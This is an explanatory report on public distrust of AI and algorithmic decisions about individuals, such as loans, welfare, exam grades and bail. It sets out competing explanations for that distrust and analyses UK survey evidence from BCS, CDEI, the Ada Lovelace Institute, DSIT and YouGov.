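# Public distrust of AI decisions about one's own life, and the competing explanations of it

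## What it means for an AI system to decide about a person

Banks, welfare offices, employers, courts and hospitals use computer systems to make decisions about individual people, or to help their staff make them. These systems can determine who gets a loan, who keeps a benefit, whose job application reaches a manager and which defendants wait for trial at home. Many people say they do not want AI to make such decisions about them. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason matters in practice because a bank that responds to distrust with a more accurate system wastes its money if people were objecting to something other than accuracy.

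Studies from before about 2022 usually call these systems algorithms, and later studies usually call them AI, though the technology is often much the same. Nobody has settled which technologies count as AI. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists credit scoring, ChatGPT and facial recognition as technologies that might. Credit scoring is the easiest case to follow from start to finish.

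### One loan application

When a woman asks her bank for a loan, the bank gathers facts about her from her application form and from a credit agency, which keeps records of how people have handled their debts. Belton and colleagues built a small working model of the next step, using credit files that the FCA holds. The model predicted whether an applicant would miss a scheduled payment in the next twelve months, based on facts such as her income, her total credit card limit and the number of debt collection accounts that creditors had opened against her in the past two years.

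A model of this kind predicts an applicant's behavior from the history of people who resemble her, without access to her intentions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described the underlying assumption that a person placed in a group with similar characteristics will behave as others in that group have. The result is usually a single number, the score.

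The bank then picks a threshold, lends to applicants who score above it and refuses the rest. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt use simulated applicants to show that no threshold sorts every applicant correctly, because the scores of people who would repay overlap with those of people who would default. If the bank raises the threshold, it lends to fewer people who would default but refuses more who would repay.

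Where the threshold belongs depends on what the bank wants. In an example from Wattenberg and colleagues, a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700. Suppose the score gives each applicant's true chance of repaying. A bank that only wanted to be right as often as possible would lend to everyone with a better than even chance. A bank that wants profit needs a chance of at least 70%, because seven repaid loans earn $2,100 and three defaults lose the same amount. If a hundred applicants each have a 60% chance, the profit-seeking bank refuses them all, although about sixty would have repaid. The software works correctly in this example, and those sixty are refused because of the threshold that people at the bank chose. Real lenders weigh more factors, but their thresholds are also choices that people make.

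### Two ways to be wrong

Those sixty are cases of *wrongful refusal*, in which the system turns down someone it should have approved. The opposite error, a *wrongful grant*, is approving someone who then defaults, cheats or fails to appear in court. A bank loses money on a wrongful grant and learns of the mistake when the payments stop. A wrongful refusal harms the applicant, and the bank may never learn of it because she gets no loan to repay.

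A wrongful refusal of this sort is also a *miscategorisation*, meaning that the system has put a person in a class, such as "too risky", where she does not belong. Thresholds are one cause. Belton and colleagues included three others in an experiment that asked 8,860 British adults to imagine being each applicant and to accept or challenge the lender's decision. In one case, the lender refused an applicant because of a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, the lender refused an applicant who earned £180,000 a year and was using 11% of the available credit, because the model considered only debt collection accounts. In the third, the model ignored an income of £280,000.

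Among participants who saw a plain overview of all the data available to the model, 92% challenged the refusal based on false data and 77% challenged the one based on debt collections alone, but only 51% challenged the one that ignored the applicant's income. The researchers used their own predictions to decide what counted as a mistake, so the last two cases are somewhat debatable.

The technical names for the two errors can switch between studies, because a "positive" is whatever the builders of a system want to detect. In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) treat good behaviour as the positive, so a wrongful refusal is a "false negative". In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) report an experiment about bail, where the model predicts which defendants will miss their trial.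 The equivalent error there, keeping a defendant in jail who would have turned up, is a "false positive". Harrison and colleagues described this error to participants in ordinary words because they feared the term would confuse them.

### Subjects and users, deciding and advising

The woman who applies for the loan is the *decision subject*, the person the bank is deciding about. The loan officer who reads her score is a user, like a doctor who consults a diagnostic program or a judge who looks at a risk score. Knowles and colleagues limit their theory to decision subjects and expect distrust among decision makers to be different. That seems right, because a loan officer can watch how the system performs over many cases, while the applicant gets one answer, about herself.

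The same person can use AI for advice and be subject to its decisions. Consumer research by the FCA found that 16% of consumers use AI to support their personal finances, mostly to summarise, explain and compare information rather than to make decisions for them. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two mortgages can ignore its answer, but she can't ignore the score a lender's system gives her application. Widespread use of AI is therefore poor evidence that people accept its decisions about them.

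Systems that decide also differ, at least on paper, from systems that advise. A computer system makes an *automated decision* wholly or mainly by itself, while an advisory system gives a score or a warning to a person, who then decides. The SCHUFA case shows how easily this distinction becomes unclear. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

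The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores. The CJEU therefore ruled that producing the score was itself a decision, and so fell under the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The judges also worried that if only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have that information.

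People may not know what role an AI system plays in a decision about them. Belton and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had helped a lender decide, and later asked what the algorithm did. Even in the best of the four groups, only 46% chose the correct answer, which was that it compared applicants with similar profiles and flagged the risky ones for manual review. So when people tell a pollster that they object to decisions by AI, it is hard to be sure whether they are picturing a system that makes the final decision or an employee who decides after seeing the system's score.

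### Four measures that pass for trust

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers, too, often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than a hundred times in the average paper, though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. For decisions about people, it helps to distinguish four measures.

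*Stated trust* is a person's answer to a direct question, such as whether they trust AI to decide on a loan. *Comfort* is how they would feel if AI made the decision. The two can differ, as when a patient believes that a diagnostic program is reliable but still dreads having it decide her treatment. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) notes more generally that what people think about AI differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. It also reports that the vast majority of survey questions about AI have asked what people think, and that results depend heavily on how the pollster frames the question.

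*Perceived fairness* is a rating of a decision or of how the decision maker reached it. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies and separated the fairness of the outcome, the fairness of the procedure, the quality of the explanation and respect for the person's privacy. Most of the studies concentrated on outcomes. In those that looked at procedure, some computer scientists considered only which facts about a person go into the system, while social scientists usually also considered whether the system treats people consistently and whether anyone can reverse the result.

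The last of the four measures is *choice*, in which researchers offer participants a human and a machine and ask which they would prefer. It is the only one that requires a comparison, so its results can differ from those of the other measures in either direction. Someone who distrusts an algorithm may still choose it over a judge she distrusts more.

In an experiment on bail decisions, Harrison and colleagues showed each of 502 online workers in the United States two imperfect models for granting bail. One of the models did not use race and granted bail to more African-American than white defendants. Of the people who saw it, 80.6% called it mostly or completely fair. Only 44.4% of them said they would prefer a model to a human judge, even though they could choose whichever of their two models they liked better. So at least a third of them thought the model was fair but did not prefer a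 model to a judge.

This was one of twelve groups and had about forty people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But it was also the group most favourable to models, and a poll that asked its members only about fairness would have found broad approval.

### The puzzle

Knowles and colleagues write that AI increasingly outperforms human decision makers, yet much of the public distrusts it to make decisions that affect their lives. They cite a 2020 survey by BCS, the British professional body for computing, which they read as showing that most people do not trust AI to decide about any aspect of their lives. Much of the literature attributes this distrust to a lack of confidence that the technology will work correctly. Knowles and colleagues argue that this cannot explain why people prefer a human decision maker whom the AI outperforms.

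The bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues, cited as evidence that people prefer a human judge to a model, is weaker support than the argument needs. The experiment compared flawed models with one another and then asked participants about a judge, but it did not compare either model's accuracy with a judge's. Participants who chose the judge may simply have assumed that the judge would make fewer mistakes. Showing that people prefer a human even when they know the machine does better requires experiments in which participants have that knowledge.

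There are three main explanations of the distrust. The first is that people think the system will make mistakes, in which case good evidence of its performance should persuade them to trust it. The second is that people fear being miscategorised. They expect a system that protects its owner against granting requests it should refuse to mark them as untrustworthy when they are not. Knowles and colleagues proposed this explanation and restated it a year later in *Humble AI* (2023). The third is that people want a person to look at their own case and answer for the result, however well the system performs on average.

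## What the BCS surveys asked and found

The survey that Knowles and colleagues cite is a YouGov poll for BCS. According to Research Live's *Most UK adults do not trust algorithms*, YouGov questioned a representative sample of 2,076 UK adults online between 28 August and 1 September 2020. BCS announced that most people "do not trust computers to make decisions about any aspect of their lives". The figure behind this was that 53% had no faith in any organisation to use algorithms when making judgements about them. Few people trusted any particular organisation or sector either:

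| Organisation or sector | Share who trusted its use of algorithms |
|---|---|
| NHS | 17% |
| Financial services | 16% |
| Intelligence agencies | 12% |
| Police | 11% |
| Large technology companies | 11% |
| Social media companies | 8% |
| Education | 7% |
| Social services | 7% |
| Armed forces | 7% |

UKAuthority's trade report *Survey reveals little trust in algorithms in public services* gives 17% for education and 7% for the NHS. These two figures are swapped, since the same article ranks the NHS first, ahead of financial services at 16%.

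BCS found that young adults were less wary than older people. In education, 16% of people aged 18 to 24 trusted the use of algorithms, compared with 5% of those over 55. In the NHS, private health care and local councils, trust was 30% among the younger group, the most trusting of any age group, and 14% among the over-55s. When asked about algorithms in public life generally, 42% of the younger group and 63% of the older group felt negative.

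BCS also reported that the share who trusted no organisation ranged from 48% in Scotland to 57% in Wales. A representative sample of this size would include only about a hundred people in Wales, so the difference may be due to chance.

### The exam grades of 2020

The poll came just after a national row about an algorithm. Because of COVID-19, the government had cancelled that summer's GCSEs, which pupils take at sixteen, and A-levels, which decide most university places in England. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to produce grades without them. For each subject, schools submitted the grade that teachers expected each pupil to get and a ranking of the pupils. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the predicted grades.

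BCS's *The Exam Question* (2020) describes roughly how Ofqual then set grades in many schools. Ofqual used a school's past results, adjusted somewhat for how well its pupils had done in earlier exams, to calculate how many of each grade the school should get in each subject. It then gave out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Suppose a school entered thirty pupils for chemistry and the calculation gave it three A grades and one fail. The pupil ranked fourth would miss an A even if her work deserved one, and the pupil ranked last would fail even if he would have passed the exam. This method was arithmetic on school records, which is far from what most people now mean by AI.

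Freeguard's *Four things government must learn from the A-level algorithm fiasco*, published by the Institute for Government, a think tank, reports that about 40% of A-level grades in England, Wales and Northern Ireland came out below teachers' estimates. Strong pupils at weak schools and pupils at schools that had improved quickly lost out most. Ofqual relied far more on teachers' grades where few pupils took a subject, which tended to favour private school pupils because small classes are common in private schools.

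Many teachers had been generous, so not every lowered grade was a mistake. Ofqual's own tests, which ran its model on earlier years and compared the results with pupils' actual exam grades, are a better guide to the errors. Huy Duong, a parent who had warned of the algorithm's flaws before results day, analysed these tests in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*. He found that the best model got about 35% of A-level biology grades wrong and about 50% of French ones. The error rate in biology was almost 35% for a group of 49 pupils and 45% for a group of 24. Exam grades are unreliable too. Ofqual estimated that a 2018 grade had only a 61% chance of being correct in English language, though the figure was 96% in maths. Duong calculated that even a 25% error rate, which he considered very conservative, would have meant 180,000 wrong A-level grades.

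A school's past results are weak evidence about any one pupil, and at some schools they are weak evidence about the next year's class too. Duong gives the example of Matthew Arnold School in Oxford, where the share of top grades varied by a factor of three between 2017 and 2019, compared with a factor of 1.1 at Westminster. The model was therefore likely to give more pupils the wrong grade, either too high or too low, at Matthew Arnold than at Westminster.

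Ofqual had checked its results for unfairness to groups of pupils, showing that those with different characteristics would, on the whole, get the grades the statistics led it to expect. BCS pointed out that this differs from checking how many individual pupils would get grades that a reasonable person would call unjust. Ministers had also asked Ofqual to keep grades broadly in line with previous years. Duong describes a choice between holding grades down, with a high risk of injustice, and accepting the teachers' grades, with more inflation but less injustice. A bank faces much the same choice when it sets its threshold for loans.

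The government first insisted there would be no U-turn, then abandoned the calculated grades and gave pupils their teachers' grades. The head of Ofqual resigned. On 26 August, two days before YouGov began its survey, the *Guardian* reported that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had blamed a "mutant algorithm".

YouGov asked the British public about algorithms during the row over exam results, when distrust was likely to be unusually high, and the survey may also have reminded people of the row. YouGov showed every respondent a description of algorithms before the questions. A longer version of BCS's announcement, which The Voice printed, includes a definition that ends by mentioning the exam results and the "public concern over accuracy and fairness". If respondents saw that text, it may have caused some of the distrust they expressed.

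The exam row fits each of the three main explanations of distrust. The algorithm made many mistakes, it marked able pupils down because of other people's results, and no examiner read a pupil's work before the grade came out. Any of these could have made someone lose faith in algorithms that August, and the poll did not distinguish between them.

### What "no organisation" measures

BCS did not include the wording of the question in its announcement, and it summarised the answers in two different ways. It wrote in the opening sentence that people distrust computers, and in the next that they have no faith in organisations that use algorithms. The second summary is closer to the results, since every figure in the table refers to a named organisation or sector.

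Someone who trusts none of the organisations to use algorithms may think that algorithms make bad decisions. She may instead think that her council or bank would use a good algorithm against her, or she may not trust them to judge her by any method. To distinguish these views, YouGov would have needed to ask about the same organisations making the same decisions without an algorithm. BCS reported no such comparison, so the 53% figure doesn't show that people prefer a human to decide.

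The differences between organisations don't settle the question either. More than twice as many people trusted the NHS as trusted the education sector. This might mean that people care more about who uses an algorithm than about the technology, but the NHS and schools also make different decisions. BCS linked the three highest figures to medical diagnosis, credit scoring and national security. People may have put the NHS first because they like it, or because they think computers are better suited to diagnosis than to grading pupils who never sat the exam.

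The low figures for each organisation appear to come from a list on which people ticked the organisations they trusted, with a separate option for none. If so, the 83% who did not tick the NHS include people who were unsure or had never thought about it, so it would be wrong to say that 83% distrust the NHS's algorithms. The 53% figure for "none" would be firmer, because those people had to choose that answer.

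### A milder result from the government's polling

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the UK government had set up to advise it on data and AI, also commissioned polls that year. The polling company Deltapoll questioned more than 2,000 UK adults for it in late July, before the exam results, and again in mid-October. In July, 57% were aware that algorithms might be supporting decisions about them. CDEI reported that 19% of these people disagreed in principle with a "fair and accurate" algorithm helping to make such decisions. By October, awareness had risen to 62% and disagreement to 23%.

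Deltapoll asked a very different question from BCS, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict BCS's. According to the polling appendix to CDEI's *Review into Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Deltapoll asked respondents to agree or disagree that they did not mind whether a decision about them was "supported by a machine", so long as it was "fair and accurate". It put this only to people who already had some awareness of such systems, so around two fifths of the sample never got the question. Those who disagreed made up about 11% of the whole sample in July and 14% in October.

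The condition that the algorithm be fair and accurate matters most, because someone who thinks algorithms are usually unfair or inaccurate can still agree that a fair and accurate one would be fine. The same person could tell YouGov that no organisation deserves her trust, because she expects none of them to use one. Both polls can be right if many people accept these systems in principle but distrust the ones they are likely to encounter.

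Most objections disappeared once the question assumed that the system worked. That fits the view that people doubt the technology, but it also fits the view that they fear being miscategorised, since an accurate decision about someone has not put them in the wrong class. The result is only weak evidence against the view that people want a person to look at their case, because a decision "supported by" a machine still leaves room for that person, and Deltapoll's introduction said that fully automated decisions were rare. People can be much less comfortable with AI that replaces a person than with AI that helps one. Freeguard cites other government polling in which 80% of the public would be comfortable with AI that helped a doctor, but only 19% with AI used instead of one.

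CDEI (2020) took its results to suggest that people care more about whether a decision is fair than about whether an algorithm helped make it. This is plausible, but the question did not offer a choice between a fair decision by a person and an equally fair one by a machine.

The effect of the exam row is also open to dispute. CDEI saw no "step change" in attitudes between July and October. Deltapoll, in a website account of its 2020 and 2021 work for CDEI, wrote that the issue had "exploded into the mainstream" and that more and more people thought algorithms an inherently problematic way to make decisions. The published figures are more consistent with CDEI's view. More than 1,100 people answered each time, so a rise of four percentage points is probably not just chance, but it is small. Some of the rise may have come from people who first heard of such systems because of the exams and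 so joined the group that Deltapoll questioned in October. Memory of the row may also have faded. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study for CDEI, participants knew almost nothing about algorithms in the public sector, and only a few remembered the A-level one.

CDEI was an interested party because its chair, Roger Taylor, also chaired Ofqual. CDEI disclosed this in its review and said that Taylor had stepped back from changes to the final version after the controversy.

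### The later BCS polls

YouGov ran another poll for BCS between 16 and 19 October 2020, with 2,063 adults. Research Live's *Public backs independent regulation for IT industry* reported that 63% did not trust computer science graduates to write software that makes life decisions for them. According to Mitchell's *UK recovery needs Computer Science graduates who are competent and ethical* (2021), people rejected the narrower statement that students graduating in the subject "are qualified to write software that makes life decisions about people". Someone could disagree with that and still trust software written by experienced engineers. Mitchell, then BCS's director of policy, accepted that nobody could expect a new graduate to have such experience.

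Half of the people in the October poll thought they could trust computer scientists to create AI that would improve their quality of life. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 53% who had trusted no organisation six weeks earlier, because the samples and questions differ. But it suggests that many people were hopeful about AI in general, while few trusted any given organisation to judge them with an algorithm.

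In August 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,202 adults for BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025). It found that 52% trusted IT professionals at least a fair amount to put the public first when working on major systems, though only 6% trusted them a great deal. Another 37% had little or no trust, and 11% were unsure. Of those surveyed, 60% had experienced a major system outage, and 45% had received incorrect or delayed service because of IT problems.

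BCS's polls show no trend in either direction, because the 53% who expressed distrust in 2020 and the 52% who expressed trust in 2025 were answering different questions. The 2020 poll asked about organisations that use algorithms to judge people, while the 2025 poll asked about the people who build and run systems. The 2020 figure also predates ChatGPT. Other British surveys did repeat their questions, and NatCen, for example, found growing concern about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare.

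BCS has an interest in how people read these results, because it accredits computing degrees, awards chartered status and keeps a register of IT professionals. After the exam row it objected to critics who called algorithms "prejudice engines", and argued that the country should focus on making data science a proper profession. In the October 2020 poll, 62% wanted programmers to hold chartered status. In 2025, 85% agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow a code of conduct, "like doctors or lawyers". BCS then recommended that public bodies use a register for such staff, and proposed its own.

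This doesn't make YouGov's numbers wrong, but it helps explain why the later polls focus far more on professionals than on the people their systems judge. In 2025, 75% said they would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a register and bound by a code. A register might reassure someone who thinks careless programmers cause bad decisions. It would do less to reassure a pupil whose grade depended on her school's past results, because the programmers could have followed every professional rule and still built the system Ofqual wanted.

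## What other surveys find about AI decisions

Most people in Britain remain uneasy about AI making decisions that affect them, but later surveys do not support BCS's claim that this extends to "any aspect of their lives". The most detailed evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, for which NatCen questioned 3,513 UK adults between 25 October and 24 November 2024. It found that 63% were not comfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. But 86% thought AI would be beneficial for assessing someone's risk of cancer from a scan, compared with 47% for assessing eligibility for welfare benefits.

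The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. NatCen invited members of a panel it had recruited at random, and 62% of them took part. Interviewers phoned people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk. These methods make the sample more trustworthy than the sample in a typical online poll, where people have usually signed up to take surveys. Respondents rated how beneficial each use of AI would be and, separately, how much it concerned them, so someone could see a large benefit and still be very concerned.

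The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute ran an earlier version of the survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), with 4,010 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the annual British Social Attitudes report, broke down the 2024 answers by political outlook. The chapter isn't independent confirmation of the 2024 survey, because it uses the same respondents.

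### Welfare

The share of people concerned about AI assessing eligibility for welfare benefits rose from 44% in 2022 to 59% in 2024. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes this as the sharpest rise for any use that both surveys covered. The share who thought such systems were beneficial hardly changed.

Only about half of the 2022 sample answered the questions about welfare, because respondents were each asked about only some uses of AI. A rise of fifteen percentage points is still far too large to be due to chance, but changes in method may explain part of it. The later survey used a panel from a different company, added Northern Ireland, and revised its definition of AI to mention systems that generate text, images, music or videos. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore treats comparisons between the two surveys as a sign of the trend, not as conclusive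 evidence.

It is also unclear why people became more worried. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the 2022 fieldwork began, so respondents in 2024 may have been picturing a different kind of technology. They were no more likely than respondents in 2022 to have heard of AI being used in welfare systems (18% against 19%). Some of the new concern was about privacy. The share who worried that these systems would make personal information less safe rose from 19% to 33%.

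Political outlook makes a large difference to these views. Sippy and colleagues subtracted each person's level of concern from the benefit they saw, to give a score from -3 to +3. For welfare, the most left-wing third of respondents averaged -0.6 and the most right-wing third +0.2. The gap between the most libertarian and most authoritarian thirds was almost as wide, with averages of -0.5 and +0.2. The researchers had expected people on the right to like automation because it would enforce rules more strictly. Whatever the reason, a sizeable part of the public mildly favours a use that worries most people. Concern also varies with income and ethnicity, which is relevant to whether the people most at risk of a wrongful refusal are the most distrustful.

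*Public attitudes to data and AI*, a regular survey by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), included an experiment on which uses of AI people prefer. In August 2023, DSIT showed 4,225 UK adults pairs of situations and asked in which of the two they would prefer AI to be used. Each situation combined a purpose, a possible benefit such as greater speed, and a possible risk such as bias. Half of the participants saw the risks stated as risks, and the other half saw them reworded as safeguards. For example, "the technology will be biased against certain groups" became a promise to identify and reduce bias. DSIT then estimated how often people would choose each purpose, with 50% meaning that the purpose neither attracted nor repelled them.

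| Purpose of the AI system | Chosen, risks stated | Chosen, safeguards stated |
|---|---|---|
| Detect cancer from an X-ray scan | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Identify people who need help with energy bills | 61.4% | 58.3% |
| Assess eligibility for welfare benefits | 44.5% | 46.2% |
| Screen CVs to select job candidates | 40.4% | 42.1% |
| Mark students' homework | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Assess the risk of failing to repay a loan | 32.8% | 35.5% |

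The gap between energy bills and welfare benefits is striking because both uses involve a computer judging whether someone is short of money. One difference is that a system looking for people who need help with energy bills can overlook someone, but it does not reject a claim she has made, as a benefits system can. This difference fits the idea that people fear being refused what they deserve. The gap could also reflect sympathy for people facing high energy bills, or many people's expectation that they will never claim benefits. DSIT did not test these explanations against each other.

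The purpose of the system accounted for about 61% of the influence on people's choices, compared with 24% for the risks and 15% for the benefits. Telling people that AI "could be" more accurate than the alternative made a situation hardly more attractive than telling them it could be cheaper. They may not have believed the accuracy claim, so this is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter to them.

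### Police and hospitals

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey, more people saw a benefit in facial recognition for policing and surveillance than in any other use it asked about. The share who thought it beneficial was 91%, up from 86% in 2022, while 39% were concerned. A false match could lead the police to accuse an innocent person, but the survey presented the technology as a way to find wanted criminals and missing people. Many respondents probably imagined being protected by it rather than being picked out. Black and Asian respondents were more concerned than the public as a whole, which would make sense if they found it easier to imagine being the suspect.

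Support for facial recognition is also weak evidence of how people view AI in other criminal justice decisions. Matching a face to a watchlist gives the police a lead but does not determine whether someone gets bail or how long a sentence should be. Neither survey by the two institutes covered bail or sentencing.

In health, people's views of AI depend heavily on the task. In 2022, 88% thought AI was beneficial for assessing cancer risk, and 86% did in 2024, with people on the left and right giving it almost the same score. But in 2024 only 36% saw a benefit in mental health chatbots, and 63% were concerned about them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's research review *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) similarly found that people viewed some uses in health and science positively but were concerned about decisions such as welfare eligibility.

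People give more lukewarm answers when asked about health care in general. In DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), based on 4,947 online interviews that summer, 52% expected AI to have a positive impact on health care, compared with 57% in 2022 and 51% in 2023. Health care also topped the list of areas where respondents thought governments should manage AI carefully, with 29% ranking it in their top three.

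People are much less positive about AI when asked whether they trust it. In a December 2025 YouGov poll of UK adults, 18% trusted AI in the health sector and 48% distrusted it. These results are all compatible, because the same person may be glad that a program looks for tumours, expect AI to improve hospitals overall, and still not trust it. How far AI should go in treatment decisions is a separate question, which King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) covers.

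### Loans and jobs

Survey findings on AI in lending depend heavily on how the question is asked. In YouGov's December poll, people viewed AI less favourably in financial services than in health, with 15% trusting it and 53% distrusting it. In both surveys by the two institutes, however, people saw more benefit than concern in using AI to assess whether someone will repay a loan, and they rated this use more favourably than AI for welfare. DSIT's participants, by contrast, chose welfare more often than loans.

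The most likely explanation is that the questions measured different things. The institutes asked people to rate each use separately, while DSIT asked where they would prefer AI to be used. Someone might think computer scoring of loans is useful and fairly harmless, but still prefer to see AI speed up benefit claims rather than help banks. DSIT's 33% for loans therefore shows only that people tended to prefer other purposes when comparing them with loans. It doesn't measure how many people would accept AI in lending.

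In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute found that more than half of people were concerned about AI assessing whether applicants were suitable for a job. This was one of only five uses, out of seventeen in the survey, for which concern exceeded perceived benefit. The others were autonomous weapons, driverless cars and two kinds of targeted advertising. So people felt worse about a computer judging job applications than about one judging claims for welfare benefits, where concern and perceived benefit were about equal. The 2024 survey put every question to every respondent, which limited it to eight uses of AI. Hiring was not among them, so the institutes' data don't show whether concern about it has grown as well.

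### From helping to deciding

In YouGov's polling, 28% of people trusted AI to provide information or recommendations, but only 14% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. Distrust was 42% for information and recommendations and 60% for decisions and actions. YouGov's summary gives 18% as the share who trusted AI with decisions and actions, but its detailed results show 1% who trusted it "a lot" and 13% who trusted it "somewhat". YouGov put its general questions to 1,287 people on 4 December and its questions about AI taking action to 1,187 people on 8 December, so the two sets of answers probably come from different people. Both groups were representative of UK adults, and the gap in trust is large enough that the difference in samples hardly matters.

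When YouGov asked people what they would never trust AI to do, 72% chose acting on their behalf without their approval for each action, 64% chose financial decisions, and 42% chose travel decisions.

However, these questions are about an AI system that acts "on your behalf", which sounds more like an assistant that books a flight or moves money between accounts than a system that makes decisions about you. People might dislike a benefits office's scoring system more than such an assistant, because they cannot opt out of it, or less, because they don't have to supervise it or regret choosing a bad one. The government polling that Freeguard cites comes closer to the position of a decision subject. In that polling, people were far less comfortable with AI that replaces a doctor than with AI that helps one.

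The two institutes asked about AI "assessing" welfare eligibility or loan risk without saying who makes the final decision. Polling about doctors suggests that acceptance depends heavily on this. If the same is true for welfare and loans, specifying the role of officials and bank staff could have noticeably changed the results.

### Using AI and being judged by it

Unfamiliarity with AI cannot explain most of this reluctance, because a majority of people now use it. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026, and 59% had used generative AI, such as ChatGPT, in the previous three months. Three quarters of the users who answered online used it at least once a week. In YouGov's poll, 34% of adults said they had used AI tools frequently over the past year, and another 25% said occasionally.

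In total, 59% had used AI at least occasionally, while 60% did not trust it to make decisions or take actions. If both samples represent the same public, at least 19% of adults belong to both groups, and probably more. Adults aged 18 to 24 used AI the most, with 58% using it frequently, but only 20% of them trusted it with decisions or actions and 56% did not.

Some people use AI reluctantly. Opinium surveyed 2,000 members of the public in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the future of work*. The university's announcement, *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*, reports that 48% would rather avoid AI, but 43% expected to use it in future and only 26% expected not to. Others are selective about what they use AI for. In the 2024 survey by the two institutes, 67% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT to search for answers or were open to doing so. For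 help with a job application, 53% had used one or were open to it, and 39% said they would not want to.

Trust in AI has not risen as its use has grown. YouGov found that 20% of people trusted AI more than they had a year earlier, 24% trusted it less, and half had not changed their minds. According to the ONS, Britain's official statistics office, the share of adults who disagree that AI will benefit them rose from 20% in August 2025 to 27% in its latest figures, though 36% agree. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults in June 2026 for King's College London and RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 52% saw more risks than benefits in AI, up from 48% in October 2023.

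These changes are in the same direction, but a rise of four points over almost three years is small. The questions were about AI in general, so respondents could have been thinking of job losses or fake videos. The rise in concern about welfare remains the best British evidence that people have become more worried about AI decisions in particular.

### Britain and the United States

Trust in AI is also low outside Britain. In the United States, YouGov found no business sector where more people trusted AI than distrusted it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, the American polling organisation Pew found in 2022 that less than half of the US public thought AI technologies would improve on the current situation.

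The politics of AI do seem to differ between the United States and Britain, so American findings about who distrusts AI, and what they want done about it, may not hold in Britain. Sippy and colleagues cite American research in which conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed government oversight of it. In Britain, people on the right saw more benefit relative to concern than people on the left for nearly every use. They were also almost as likely to say that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI (70%, compared with 76% on the left).

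### How wording moves the result

The closest match to the BCS poll is a 2025 YouGov poll on AI in health and financial services. In BCS's 2020 poll, 17% trusted the NHS to use algorithms and 16% trusted financial services to do so, and YouGov's figures are within a percentage point of these. YouGov also measured distrust, and found that about a third of people neither trusted nor distrusted AI in each sector, a group that BCS's figures could not show. Trust is therefore as low as BCS reported, but only about half of people actively distrust AI in these sectors.

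People trust the same organisations far more when the question does not mention algorithms. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 85% generally trusted the NHS to act in their best interest, and 68% trusted banks and other financial institutions. The NHS figure is nearly 70 points higher than in BCS's survey, where the question mentioned algorithms, but that difference in wording may not explain the whole gap. DSIT asked people about each organisation in turn, while BCS's respondents apparently ticked names on a list, which usually produces lower figures. Trusting the NHS's intentions also differs from trusting any particular way it makes decisions. The comparison still counts against the idea that people who reject the NHS's algorithms simply dislike the NHS.

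The way a survey describes a system can affect whether most people say they are comfortable with it. DSIT's 2025/26 survey found that 79% of adults were comfortable with public sector organisations using the data they collect to make better decisions and deliver services. The figure for businesses was 77%. But 63% told the two institutes that they were not comfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives. DSIT's wording doesn't mention AI or the respondent's own life, and it describes the decisions as better. A model that uses council records to decide who gets a benefit would fit both descriptions, so its supporters and its opponents could each cite a majority.

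Rewording does not always have such a large effect. In DSIT's 2023 experiment, mentioning safeguards instead of risks changed each purpose's score by about three points at most and left the four most popular purposes in the same order. Safeguards may still reassure people, because participants had to choose one of two situations. If safeguards had made every use of AI more acceptable, the scores could have stayed much the same.

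Survey results also depend on who answers. In the summer of 2024, about six in ten of DSIT's online respondents said they had used AI chatbots in the past three months. That autumn, only 40% of NatCen's randomly recruited sample had used one for any of the tasks it listed. The questions were not identical, but online polls probably over-represent people who are at ease with technology, and so may understate wariness. DSIT also interviewed people with very little experience of digital technology by phone. Among the 77 who answered a question about AI's effect on them personally, 51% expected it to be negative and 17% positive, compared with 29% and 39% online. The phone group is so small that only the direction of the difference is informative.

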